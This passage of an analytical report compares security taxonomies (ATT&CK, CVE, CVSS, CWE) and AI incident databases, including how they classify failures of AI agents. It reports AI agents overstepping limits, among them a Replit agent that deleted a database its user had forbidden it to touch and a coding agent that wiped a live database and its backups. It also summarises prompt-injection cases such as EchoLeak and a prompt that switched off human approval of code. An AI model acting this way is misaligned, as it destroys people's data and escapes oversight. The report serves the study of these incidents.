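D3 estimates that well-organised teams can adapt to version 19 in one "sprint", a work period that typically lasts a few weeks or less. Teams that had tied many dashboards directly to TA0005 and T1562 would need longer. D3 sells a product that it says adapts to such changes automatically, so it has little reason to understate the work. A few weeks is a modest amount of work for one team, but it adds up across thousands of organisations, and MITRE would hear from many of them.

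Some users still rely on old versions long after MITRE has revised the catalogue. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense maintains a table showing which of the US government's standard security controls protect against which ATT&CK techniques. The table still used version 16.1 after version 20 came out. Open Security Architecture matched its entries to current techniques using MITRE's records of which techniques had replaced which. Of the 706 current techniques and sub-techniques, 466 had at least one control, and the Center had judged that no control applied to another 96. The remaining 144, about 20%, were not in the table.

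An organisation that relied on this table could therefore miss recent techniques that MITRE had catalogued. Faster releases alone wouldn't help, because each one adds to the work of the people who maintain such tables.

### Did the old category cost any detections?

Neither MITRE's release notes nor the guidance from Elastic and D3 links a missed attack to the Defense Evasion label. The label probably caused few missed attacks directly, because detection rules usually don't use their tactic labels when they search logs. A rule that detects someone switching off antivirus software will raise the same alert under the old label and the new one.

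The label matters more when companies respond to an alert, because some use software that selects the response by tactic. If that software treated every Defense Evasion alert as an attempt to hide, a machine with disabled defences might have waited for investigation when the team should have isolated it at once. Comparing response times to similar attacks before and after MITRE split the tactic could show whether this happened, as long as the companies had changed little else.

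A broad tactic can also hide gaps in a team's defences. Suppose a team has rules for 30 of the 47 old evasion techniques and reports 64% coverage. If 29 of the techniques involve hiding and 18 involve disabling defences, the team might have rules for 27 of the first group and only three of the second. Its coverage would then be 93% for hiding but 17% for disabling. D3 expects the new tactic to make such gaps visible on coverage dashboards.

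Even separate percentages need careful reading. Strom and colleagues warn that ATT&CK is not a checklist and that covering every technique is unrealistic. Some techniques are actions that administrators routinely perform, such as looking up a computer's network settings, and an alert for every instance would overwhelm analysts. A rule may also detect only one of several ways to carry out a technique, yet be counted as full coverage.

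Many detection gaps have nothing to do with how MITRE groups techniques. A team with no rule for detecting a technique still has none after MITRE moves the technique to another tactic. D3 cites a finding by the security company CardinalOps that large organisations' monitoring systems miss roughly 79% of the ATT&CK techniques that real attackers use. That figure covers all tactics, so it can't show how much Defense Evasion contributed.

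## The CVE programme: fixed identifiers with changing classifications

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which MITRE runs with funding from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, has issued numbers for individual software flaws since 1999. An ATT&CK code instead identifies a category, so MITRE could not change what Defense Evasion covered without changing either the code or its meaning. Analysts classify each flaw with a CVE number in separate layers, an arrangement that the agent registry later borrowed.

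Heartbleed, a flaw that researchers found in the encryption library OpenSSL in 2014, has an entry in each layer. The flaw let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and private keys.

| Layer | What it records | Maintainer | Entry for Heartbleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | Which flaw it is | CVE Program | CVE-2014-0160 |
| CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) | The type of mistake behind it | MITRE | CWE-125, reading beyond the end of a block of memory |
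| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | Its severity, from 0 to 10 | FIRST, an association of incident response teams | 5.0, 7.5 or 8.7, depending on the version |

An analyst could move Heartbleed to another weakness type tomorrow, and every security advisory that cites CVE-2014-0160 would still point to the right flaw.

### Running out of numbers

Until 2014, every CVE number had four digits after the year, which allowed 9,999 flaws a year. That seemed ample in 1999, when the programme numbered fewer than 900 (Lemos, 2014, *Mitre Warns of Issues With Software Flaw ID System*). By the end of 2006, the yearly total was close to 7,000. *The CVE-10K Problem* (CVE Program, 2007), a message from CVE editor Steve Christey to the programme's editorial board, described four possible solutions to the limit and what each might break.

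Using letters as well as digits in CVE identifiers would break software that expected only digits. Random numbers in place of the year would make the identifiers harder for people to use. If 1,000 were added to the year, 3007 would look like a typing error for 2007, and readers might "correct" it to the identifier of a different flaw. A fifth digit at the end might get cut off.

Those who replied gave priority to existing users. Lawler (2007) preferred the fifth digit because it best suited CVE's established audience. Mell (2007) backed another board member's suggestion partly because it would be easy to implement in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's database of CVE records with added scores.

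The problem then became less urgent, because the yearly total fell to 4,150 in 2011. The board voted in 2013. According to the CVE Program's *CVE ID Syntax Change (Archived)*, the first vote was tied, and in the second, 15 of 18 members chose variable-length numbers over a fixed eight digits. All existing numbers remained valid. The new rule took effect in January 2014, and MITRE promised to issue a longer number by 13 January 2015 even if four-digit ones remained.

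Four months before that deadline, Christey's *CVE ID Syntax Change* (2014) warned of existing problems in at least five products or services. Only 19 organisations had declared themselves ready. Dark Reading's *New CVE Naming Convention Could Break Vulnerability Management* reported that the NVD had at first rejected longer numbers and that MITRE had found problems in its own code.

When software rejects a CVE number, the error is easy to notice. MITRE's *Technical Guidance for Handling the New CVE ID Syntax (Archived)* (2014) describes a worse error, in which software silently shortens CVE-2014-12345 to CVE-2014-1234, a valid number for an unrelated flaw. A company could then patch the wrong program and leave the vulnerable one unpatched.

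MITRE left CVE-2014-1000 to CVE-2014-1199 unissued so that truncated identifiers would cause a visible error. If software cut the last digit from any number between 10000 and 11999, the result would fall in this gap and the lookup would fail. By contrast, when MITRE later reused TA0005 in ATT&CK, old filters ran without warning.

On the deadline, MITRE published 92 longer numbers, 44 of them with six digits because some developers seemed to have allowed for only five. Two months later, the CVE Program's *Status Update on CVE ID Syntax Change* (2015) said that nobody had reported a significant error, though some developers had fixed bugs and some users were annoyed that lists no longer sorted properly. Silent errors might have gone unreported, but shortening any of the valid entries (10001 to 10039 and 100001 to 100038) to four digits would have given a number between 1000 and 1003, inside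 the gap.

Eight years passed between Christey's message and the first longer number, but this was not lock-in, because the old format never ran out. It came close, as MITRE had issued more than 9,700 four-digit numbers for 2014 by March 2015. Users influenced the choice of format and got 20 months' notice after the final vote, but they did not keep an inadequate format in use. The programme has since needed the extra room. Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, counted 48,171 CVE records for 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

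### A new format for the records

Each number has a record, a file that describes the flaw and the products it affects. In January 2022 the CVE Program announced in *Changes Coming to CVE Record Format JSON and CVE List Content Downloads* that version 5 of the record format would replace version 4 by that summer. The new format had room for severity scores and more detail about products. The programme also planned to stop offering the list in older formats, such as spreadsheets.

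The old downloads lasted two years longer than planned. In March 2023 the CVE Program (2023) declared the new system fully working, after fixing problems found in a trial period, and set a new deadline of 31 December 2023. It ended support for the old downloads on 30 June 2024. The programme's own software caused the first part of the delay. Users who hadn't switched may explain the second part, but the announcements give no reason. In April 2024 VandenBrink (2024) was still urging people to check whether their scanners and monitoring systems relied on the old files, in *The CVE's They are A-Changing!*.

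The conversion also gave about 27,000 older records incorrect dates, which the CVE Program corrected in September 2024, according to the notes on its download site. Before then, anyone counting flaws by publication date could have found a trend that didn't exist, even though every CVE number was correct.

The programme describes later updates to version 5 as "non breaking". The December 2024 update, for example, accepts all previously published records. But since July 2024 the programme has put the references it adds to a record in a separate section, so a tool that reads only the original section still runs but misses them.

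The format has also become hard to use. At an October 2025 meeting, the security researcher Jay Jacobs said that the format offered several valid places to identify the affected software, and that about 75% of the records discussed used less than a quarter of the format. The CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025) describes plans to remove unused parts in version 6. The programme may first need to settle which changes count as breaking, because its rules on this weren't yet sufficiently defined, according to a proposal by Brinker, a MITRE engineer.

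### One flaw, three scores

CVSS scores a flaw by how easily an attacker can use it and how much damage would follow. FIRST published version 2 in 2007, version 3 in 2015, version 3.1 in 2019 and version 4 in 2023.

Under version 2, Heartbleed gets the maximum of 10.0 for ease of attack, because an attacker needs only a network connection and no password. The loss of confidentiality counts as "partial", worth 0.275, because the attacker can't read everything on the server. This gives an impact of 10.41 × 0.275 = 2.86 and a score of:

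(0.6 × 2.86 + 0.4 × 10.0 − 1.5) × 1.176 = 5.0

Version 3 replaced "partial" and "complete" with "low" and "high". A loss can now be high even if the attacker gets only some of the data, provided those data are important enough, as private keys are. A high loss scores 0.56, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Adding 3.89 for ease of attack and rounding up gives a score of 7.5.

The new definition matters more here than the new formula, since version 2's formula would have given 7.8 if the loss had been rated as complete.

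Version 4 replaces the formula with 270 groups of possible answers, which experts ranked. Software looks up the group that matches a given set of answers and adjusts the score within it. The version 4 answers that correspond to Heartbleed's version 3.1 score give a score of 8.7.

| CVSS version | Heartbleed's score | Does a rule for 7.0 and above apply? | Does a rule for 8.0 and above apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
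| 2 | 5.0 | No | No |
| 3.1 | 7.5 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 8.7 | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a hospital allows itself a week to patch any flaw that scores 7.0 or more. It would treat Heartbleed as urgent under CVSS version 3.1 but not under version 2. If it moved from version 2 to version 3.1 and kept its threshold, its list of urgent flaws could grow without any increase in danger.

Different versions stay in use together for years. The NVD gave new flaws version 2 scores until July 2022, seven years after version 3 came out, and it has kept the old scores. Each score carries its version number, as supporters of versioning recommend, but that helps only if the hospital's rule checks the number. If the rule accepts whichever score is available, it may treat two equally serious flaws differently because one has a version 4 score and the other only a version 3.1 score. Speakers at the October 2025 workshop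 warned that version 4 was "not a drop-in replacement".

The layers partly depend on each other. CVE records could not hold version 4 scores until the programme updated the record format. The CVE Program's *CVE Workshop Presentations Fall 2023* (2023) scheduled the update for early 2024, and the programme deployed it in May 2024, six months after FIRST published version 4.

### Retiring a weakness type

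When MITRE retires a CWE entry, it keeps the page under the old number and puts "DEPRECATED" at the start of the name, so an old CVE record that cites the entry still leads to an explanation. For example, CWE-132 duplicated CWE-170, so its page now directs readers to CWE-170. ATT&CK would call an entry with a named replacement "revoked", but CWE uses "deprecated" whether or not there is a replacement.

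MITRE has a milder option for entries that are valid but too vague. Each entry has a label showing whether analysts may use it to classify real flaws: allowed, allowed with review, discouraged or prohibited. MITRE discourages CWE-20, "Improper Input Validation", because analysts often chose it when a more specific type would have fitted. Old records can keep CWE-20, so nobody has to reclassify them, and the category should grow more slowly. A chart of new CWE-20 records may then show a decline because analysts have changed their habits, even if programmers make the same mistakes as before.

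MITRE also depends on others to follow its advice. About 480 organisations, mostly software companies, can assign CVE numbers as CVE Numbering Authorities. At the workshop, MITRE's Connor Mullaly said that these organisations still chose weakness types too general to show what had caused a flaw. Mullaly's working group is developing a language-model tool to help them.

### Does the separation prevent lock-in?

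CVE numbers can stay fixed while classifications change because they contain little beyond a year and a serial number. They include almost no threat model that could become outdated.

Users still depend on the other two layers. The hospital's rule relies on CVSS, and a chart of programming mistakes relies on CWE. Maintainers can revise either scheme without breaking the CVE numbers, which probably makes revision easier, but users can also stay with an old version for years.

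A problem receives a CVE identifier only if it counts as a vulnerability under the programme's rules. Analysts can change a record's other classifications at any time, but a problem that the rules exclude has no CVE record to reclassify. It can be hard to decide whether a failure of an AI system counts as a vulnerability.

### What CVE counts as a vulnerability

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority Operational Rules* (2025) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker might read private data, alter something without permission or stop a system from working. The definition also mentions conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy".

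NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that failures such as leaked training data look like vulnerabilities but don't fit the definition, and that CVE numbers should go to flaws in the software around a model. NVIDIA publishes AI models, so it has an interest in whether they receive CVE numbers.

The part about security policies leaves room for disagreement. If a company instructs its model never to reveal customers' addresses and a cleverly worded request gets the model to reveal one, the request has arguably violated an explicit policy. The programme's AI Working Group asked its members which cases should get a CVE number, and the answers were "surprisingly mixed", according to the CVE Program (2025).

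Harmful behaviour without an attacker fits the CVE system much less well. If a chatbot encourages a distressed user to self-harm, nobody has broken in, stolen data or interrupted the service. A CVE record also normally lists the affected versions of a product so that readers can install a fixed one. But a model may give a harmful answer once in 50 conversations, and retraining may make such answers rarer without eliminating them, so there may be no version that counts as fixed.

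Leaving such cases out is reasonable for CVE's main users, who need to know which software to patch. But it would mislead someone who measured AI safety by counting AI-related CVE records, because a chatbot that harmed thousands of people in this way would add nothing to the total.

### A weakness type for prompt injection

Traditional software usually separates commands from data. Cisco notes that AI systems generally don't, which makes their weaknesses harder to identify and manage. Prompt injection exploits this lack of separation by hiding instructions in text that a model reads, such as an email or web page.

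MITRE gave this weakness its own type, CWE-1427, in November 2024. It used parts of a proposal made about 20 months earlier, in March 2023, according to the entry's history in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a copy kept by Luxembourg's incident response centre. Users' dependence on old categories is unlikely to explain the delay, because a new entry would not have broken anyone's existing rules. The history also lists two later proposals and several working meetings, so agreeing on a definition probably took much of the time.

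CVE-2024-3303 shows how the new type works with the older layers. An attacker could use prompt injection to obtain the contents of a private issue, such as a confidential bug report, from the software platform GitLab. The flaw met the usual conditions for a CVE number because it harmed confidentiality, affected specific versions of a product, and could be fixed in new versions.

Fixing GitLab doesn't make the underlying model immune to malicious instructions. According to CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, a model often cannot distinguish them from legitimate ones. Each vulnerable application can receive its own CVE number, and CWE-1427 links them. Older weaknesses work the same way, since thousands of applications have had their own versions of the same database error.

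Even so, a count of CWE-1427 records can depend on how analysts classify flaws that fit more than one type. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists CVE-2026-78379 under CWE-1427. The flaw was in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, which AI agents use to run code. A crafted prompt could pass a setting through one tool to another and switch off human approval of the code. An analyst could reasonably have classified this as a faulty permission check, an error that long predates language models.

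### A separate taxonomy or a wider CVE?

Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that neither CVE nor general AI incident databases record what people need to know about attacks on AI systems. An attack may depend on the model's design, training data or learned weights, which companies often keep secret. Many weaknesses of AI models are already well known, but it is unclear whether anyone exploits them in practice. Details of actual attacks would therefore be more useful than another list of possible weaknesses.

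They asked twelve industry experts what a report should contain, compared the answers with existing databases and drew up a form with more than 25 questions. It covers the AI system, where its data, weights and code came from, the attack, the defences in place and the harm. When three of the authors used a draft to label real incidents, their labels mostly agreed, but they differed over harm and over whether an attack would work on other systems.

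Bieringer and colleagues also consider the case for using CVE, perhaps with a modified format, and concede that it could work if regulators required companies to disclose more about their models. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* supports this approach, arguing that new AI standards should go into frameworks the industry already trusts. The company sells security products that use such frameworks.

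CVE's strongest advantage is its existing users. An established user base makes a taxonomy hard to change, but it also makes the taxonomy worth reporting to. Software companies already assign CVE numbers, and security scanners already look for them. A separate database has to recruit contributors from scratch. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found only 40 vulnerabilities in the public AI Vulnerability Database, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023.

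The two proposals partly concern different things, because CVE assigns numbers to flaws and Bieringer and colleagues mainly want to describe incidents. If attackers used one GitLab flaw against 50 companies, the result would be one CVE record and 50 incident reports. An incident form could include a field for the CVE number, if there is one. Four of the nine databases that Bieringer and colleagues reviewed already link to other vulnerability databases. For security flaws in AI products, adding CVE numbers to incident reports looks better than replacing CVE.

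Starting afresh doesn't guarantee an up-to-date threat model either. Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy doesn't handle AI agents or systems with several models. The taxonomy covers only security, so it too would exclude the chatbot that encouraged self-harm without any attack.

### The programme's position in late 2026

The programme formed its AI Working Group in August 2024, according to Zafran's *No CVE No Problem*. By January 2025 the group was drafting guidance on when AI-related flaws should get CVE numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for that month stress explaining the reasoning early so that the guidance wouldn't surprise people. In October the group showed the board a draft "playbook" that covered prompt injection. According to the minutes for that meeting, it took a view close to NVIDIA's, that most problems arise in applications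 of AI models and not in the models themselves.

In 2026 the programme's attention shifted to AI as a tool for finding flaws in ordinary software. More than 700 people registered for its online forum on the subject in July. Speakers described a surge of reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms, and a shortage of people to check them. The forum notes (CVE Program, 2026) record support for better data and processes but no clear consensus on how far to change the programme more broadly.

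The programme has also designed a six-month pilot in which leading AI companies can assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models find in other organisations' products. The *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires a person to validate each finding and the company to give the flaw's weakness type. If the product's supplier can't assign CVE numbers itself, the AI company must wait 72 hours for another authority to act first.

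The pilot supplements the existing rules. It changes who may assign a number, but it doesn't widen the definition of a vulnerability. An AI company could therefore assign a number to a flaw that its model found in a web browser, but not to a harmful answer from the same model that involved no security flaw.

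## AI incident databases and the failures of AI agents

AI incident databases cover harms even when no security flaw is involved. A chatbot that encourages a user to self-harm belongs in one, though it may never get a CVE number. These databases are much younger than ATT&CK and CVE, and probably far fewer tools depend on their categories. If such dependence slows revision, their maintainers should have found it easier to keep up with new technology.

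The AI Incident Database's first taxonomy had a successor within about two years. The revision cut short a series of labels that would now help researchers study AI agents, and no taxonomy since has covered the whole database. The public reports behind most records also lack the details that would explain why an agent failed, and new categories can't supply those details.

### Four taxonomies

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. Eight months later, McGregor (2021) announced in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that a team at Georgetown's CSET, including a changing group of students, had labelled every incident in the database. CSET later replaced that taxonomy, now known as CSETv0, with CSETv1. The database also hosts the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy and one from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects AI risks from published frameworks.

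| Taxonomy | First published | Main subject | Incidents labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSETv0 | July 2021 | Harm, cause and type of system | 100 |
| GMF | 2022 | The system's goal, its technology and the technical failure | 188 by 2024 |
| CSETv1 | July 2023 | Harm, in more detail | 214 by 2024 |
| MIT | August 2024 | Type of risk, who or what caused it, when, and whether on purpose | 1,600 on MIT's own tracker by November 2026 |

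By Paeth and colleagues' 2024 counts, CSETv1 covered about 28% of the just over 750 incidents in the database, and GMF covered about 25%. At least 348 incidents had labels from neither. Comparing causes with harms requires incidents with labels from both, and there could have been anywhere from none to 188 of those.

GMF's share understates how well it covers the incidents it applies to, because the taxonomy covers only technical failures. The database also contains many incidents in which the technology worked as its maker intended, such as deepfakes.

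CSET's quick revision fits the idea that lightly used taxonomies are easier to change. CSET replaced a whole taxonomy in two years, while MITRE took almost six years to split Defense Evasion after separating out some ways of disabling defences. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because CSET had only 100 labelled incidents to consider and did the labelling itself.

### What CSETv1 left out

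CSETv0 had a field for what went wrong within the AI system. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives these definitions in slightly different words, along with counts.

| Label | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The system's behaviour didn't match what its designer or operator really wanted | 45 |
| Robustness | The system became unsafe because of its inputs or its surroundings | 35 |
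| Assurance | People couldn't adequately monitor or control the system while it was running | 16 |
| Unknown or unclear | | 22 |

The counts add up to 118, so some incidents had more than one label.

CSETv1 has no dedicated field for how a system failed, so annotators can describe the failure only in free text. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, they record whether they can clearly link the technology to the harm and whether someone built or used it to do harm. They also count deaths and injuries, note whether a child was involved, and distinguish tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, such as a violation of civil rights.

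An annotator using CSETv0, the 2021 taxonomy, could have labelled the Replit deletion a specification failure, because the agent did what its user had forbidden. "Assurance" might also have fitted, since repeated instructions had failed to restrain the agent. CSETv1, which replaced CSETv0, lets the annotator record a loss and a level of autonomy but has no category for the cause. The older taxonomy would therefore describe this failure better.

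The loss of the "assurance" label matters most for tracking failures of AI agents. If CSET had kept it, researchers could now check whether people are losing control of AI systems more often as companies deploy agents. The answer would have been rough, because annotators had already marked more incidents "unknown" than "assurance", and better reporting alone could have raised the count.

CSET had good reasons for the change. Paeth and colleagues explain that CSET designed CSETv1 mainly to identify tangible and intangible harm and to reduce disagreement between annotators. It is usually easier to learn from a news article whether someone was injured than why a model failed. GMF also covered causes by then, though with different categories and for only a quarter of the incidents. Still, CSET had only 100 incidents to recode, so it could have measured the break between its two versions with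 little effort by labelling the same incidents under both.

CSETv1 kept an autonomy field that analysts could probably match to the old one. CSETv0 had high, medium and low autonomy, while CSETv1 has Autonomy1, Autonomy2 and Autonomy3. Autonomy1 is the most independent level, so anyone who assumed that a higher number meant more autonomy would reverse the trend. The database's pages for the two versions also have the same introduction, which calls each the "second edition" of the taxonomy.

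### Several taxonomies side by side

In the 2021 announcement, McGregor argued that reasonable people can classify the same incident differently, so the database should host several taxonomies rather than one official version. Sidhu and colleagues largely agree. They think that conflicting definitions of an incident cause friction, because a definition determines people's obligations, but that taxonomies can coexist if they are used to answer different questions.

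This policy also avoids some of the compatibility problems that MITRE faced with ATT&CK. Adding a new taxonomy does not change existing labels or queries. The CSETv0 labels are still online, even though the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* now includes only CSETv1, GMF and MIT's.

But nobody has to keep labelling incidents. The people who contributed a taxonomy to the database are responsible for it, and a research group may run out of money, students or interest. A series of labels can then end without anyone deciding that its categories were out of date.

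An incident database's description of a taxonomy can also become outdated when the taxonomy changes elsewhere. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) described seven broad domains of risk with 23 subdomains, and called adding or removing categories a "stretch goal" for 2025. Its *Repository Update* (2025) reported that by December 2025 there was a 24th subdomain for multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with each other. In 2026 the AI Incident Database still described the MIT taxonomy as having 23 subdomains.

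This is revision lag, but probably not lock-in. Correcting the number would not have broken anyone's software, so most likely nobody updated the sentence. The labels may be more current than the description. Even so, someone trying to find failures between agents would not learn from the list that MIT had created a category for such failures.

The AI Incident Database's maintainers have tried to make contributors more reliable. The *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), posted on a test copy of the database's website, favours organisations that will maintain their taxonomy and apply it to new incidents. It also calls for unique category identifiers and, ideally, a way to map the categories to other major AI incident taxonomies. It does not require contributors who revise a taxonomy to publish a mapping from the old version to the new one. That requirement would have been the most useful rule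 when CSETv1 replaced CSETv0.

Kumar and colleagues found that two other large collections, the OECD's monitor and the AIAAIC repository, did not explicitly require information about how an agent had failed. The OECD's monitor groups news stories into incidents and hazards (events that could lead to an incident), and classifies them by harm, severity, country and the people affected. AIAAIC, whose editors select cases by hand, also includes controversies, and classifies cases by features such as risk, harm and sector. For agents, the main problem with these schemes is missing fields, and there is no sign that existing users prevented anyone from adding them.

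### The case that missing information matters more

Even if CSET had kept its causal labels, annotators would have had to choose "unknown" whenever their only source was a short news article. Critics who focus on missing data can therefore argue that the choice of taxonomy matters little until investigators have better evidence.

Paeth and colleagues, who have edited the AI Incident Database for years, divide missing facts into two kinds. Some are unavailable to the editor but known to someone else, such as the exact version of a model. Others are unattainable, because the company never logged them or someone destroyed the logs. Mandatory reporting would help only with unavailable facts. GMF's annotators mark each label "known" or "potential" and save the passage it came from, so a reader can see which causes are guesses.

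In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker send an email with hidden instructions and get the assistant to reveal confidential data. The case was well documented, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists several questions that the public advisories left open. Outsiders didn't know how Copilot's filters worked or which wordings got past them. They also couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

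Those possibilities call for different repairs. To choose between them, investigators would need the agent's activity logs, the reasoning it produced before acting, and documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the fix. Filing EchoLeak under "prompt injection" is correct but doesn't help them choose. Even the agent's reasoning might mislead them, because a model's written explanation doesn't always match the process that produced its answer.

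Such evidence can disappear quickly. When Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Under agreements with some business customers, it stored nothing. An investigator who heard about a failure two months later might find no record of what the agent had read or done.

Published details are also sometimes wrong. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to check 253 records of agent incidents against the most detailed sources the models could open. The check confirmed 168 records unchanged and led to corrections in 76, usually to a number, date or model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. One of those two came from a headline that blamed an AI agent for the loss of a whole season of a Swedish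 TV series, but the broadcaster investigated and concluded that people had made the mistake. The checking models may also have made mistakes, but an error rate anywhere near this would affect labels under any taxonomy.

Sidhu and colleagues write that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, unlike more mature high-risk fields. Proposed report forms also differ in the information they would collect. The European Commission's template focuses on identifying the exact product, a CSET proposal includes technical documentation, and the OECD's framework covers the system's autonomy and whether several AI systems interacted.

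This is a strong argument about causes, but it doesn't explain why at least 348 incidents had neither CSETv1 nor GMF labels. For many of them, someone could have recorded the type of harm or the system's autonomy from the reports editors already had. Language models now make this labelling much cheaper.

### Testing old categories on new agents

One CSETv1 field records whether an AI system was interacting with another. Its instructions tell annotators that this "happens very rarely but is possible" and give the examples of two chatbots talking to each other and two autonomous vehicles in a crash.

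That was a fair description of the incidents CSET had seen. But many agents now combine several models, with one planning the work, others doing parts of it and another checking the results. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes such arrangements as routine. An annotator who counted each model as a separate AI would answer "yes" for a large share of agent incidents, while one who treated the models as parts of a single system would answer "no" for nearly all of them.

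Either way, the field would no longer identify the unusual events that CSET had in mind. Counts of "yes" answers from 2021 and 2026 would not be comparable, even though nobody had edited the definition.

The field also doesn't record whether interaction between agents caused the failure, which is what investigators most need to know about a group of agents. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that models can each perform as expected and still fail in combination. For example, malicious instructions can spread from one agent to the next through their normal messages. A new category for failures caused by interaction would be more useful than a count of incidents in which several models were present.

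CSETv1's fields for tests have a similar problem. Annotators record separately whether developers were testing a system in controlled or in operational conditions. This distinction fits poorly when a model under test breaks into a real company's systems, as happened several times in 2026.

### Searching for agents in two databases

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how agents fail the people who use or encounter them. In June 2026 they took 2,249 records from AIAAIC and 1,505 from the AI Incident Database. The records' titles often didn't mention that an agent was involved, so they searched for agent incidents in three ways.

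The researchers checked more than 400 product names from AIAAIC's records, identified 98 as agents, and retrieved the incidents involving them. They also took every record tagged "agentic" or with "agent" or "bot" in its title. The searches found 979 records, 950 after removing duplicates. After reading the linked reports, the researchers excluded 255 records that didn't involve an agent, described no actual failure, or had nothing to do with an agent's interaction with people, which left 695.

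To see what their searches had missed, they applied the same criteria to a random 280 of the 2,775 records that no search had found, and 23 (8.2%) qualified. If that rate holds across all 2,775, the searches missed about 228 incidents and found three-quarters of the qualifying incidents in the two databases. Given the sample size, the number missed could plausibly be from about 150 to 330.

All 23 missed incidents in the sample fitted the twelve failure types already defined. The researchers took this as a sign that their taxonomy was complete, but the sample is too small to show that. If one in twenty of the missed incidents had belonged to a new type, a sample of 23 would still have had about a 31% chance of containing none of them.

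The search was difficult partly because the researchers defined "agent" broadly. The 695 incidents include a smart speaker that played music at 2 am and a companion chatbot that made unwanted sexual advances. The researchers classed 453 of the incidents as low autonomy, meaning a person was involved at each step. Only the other 242 involve systems like the agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, and a search for those alone might have been easier.

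The two databases also differ in which events they contain. The researchers compared 20 incidents with "agent" in the title from AIAAIC with 16 from the AI Incident Database and found that only six of the 30 distinct incidents appeared in both. Even with good categories, anyone counting agent failures in only one database would miss many that the other had recorded.

Recording autonomy turned out to be useful. All twelve types of failure occurred at both low and high autonomy, but in very different proportions. In 60 incidents, people could see that something was going wrong but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of these involved high autonomy. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Only five of the 54 cases of unhealthy dependence on an AI system involved high autonomy.

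Wang, Zhu and colleagues write that neither database records the autonomy level at which an agent ran. That is true of the basic records, but both CSET taxonomies have a field for it. Annotators had filled in that field for only a minority of incidents, so the AI Incident Database needed people to apply the existing category more than it needed a new one.

More detailed autonomy levels would be harder to use. Two researchers who independently sorted 139 incidents into low and high autonomy agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.95. They didn't attempt finer distinctions because they could rarely tell from the reports whether the agent needed approval, ran in the background or kept working between sessions. As a result, an agent whose user approved a plan in advance gets the same label as one whose user saw only a summary afterwards.

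The study can't show how common failures between agents are, because it left out any that didn't affect people.

### A registry designed for agents

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry to record what general databases leave out. Every record has fields for who or what acted, how autonomous the agent was, what it could do, how the event began, and whether a safeguard worked. Each record must also include a source and a supporting quotation. Its website describes the registry as "CVE for agent incidents" (Agent Incident Registry, 2026).

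The new categories separate events that a general database might mix together. The table shows how each type of event was discovered and how often someone suffered actual harm.

| How the event came to light | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or misuse seen in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that someone reported | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

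A monthly total across all four categories would mostly reflect how many vulnerabilities researchers had published. With separate categories, a reader can follow the 92 safety failures apart from the rest.

Incident databases can also show where safety tests rely on too narrow a threat model. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents. In every test, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. The Replit agent reportedly deleted a database without any attacker, and an agent could pass all the tests and still do the same. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents and so has an interest in finding gaps, but anyone can check this one from the design of the tests.

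For other fields, the registry had categories but almost no data. The sources contained no information about the outcome of safeguards for 390 of the 487 records, or 80%. The field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record. Information about the agent's authority, the cost of the damage and whether it was reversible was also too sparse to analyse. Curators can't fill in a field, even a compulsory one, if the companies involved never published the information.

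Even this new taxonomy has a large catch-all category. The field for how an event began has eight options, and 113 records, or 23%, are under "other". This number doesn't show whether the list omits a frequent cause or these records have little in common.

Data from a well-filled field can also be misleading. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, the share with actual harm was 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous systems. This gap is weak evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because the fully autonomous group contained many more attacks and failures from real use, while the assistants appeared mostly in vulnerability reports and demonstrations. When Kumar and colleagues gave every autonomy level in the full registry the same mix of event types, the shares ranged only from 34% to 45% and did not rise steadily with autonomy.

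That adjustment is unreliable because some combinations had only one or two records. A reliable comparison would require knowing how many agents of each kind were running and how often they caused no harm, which an incident database doesn't contain.

### What new categories can and can't fix

Experience with these databases suggests a rough division between problems that maintainers could fix using their existing reports and problems that require information from someone else.

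| Question about an incident | What public reports offer | What would help |
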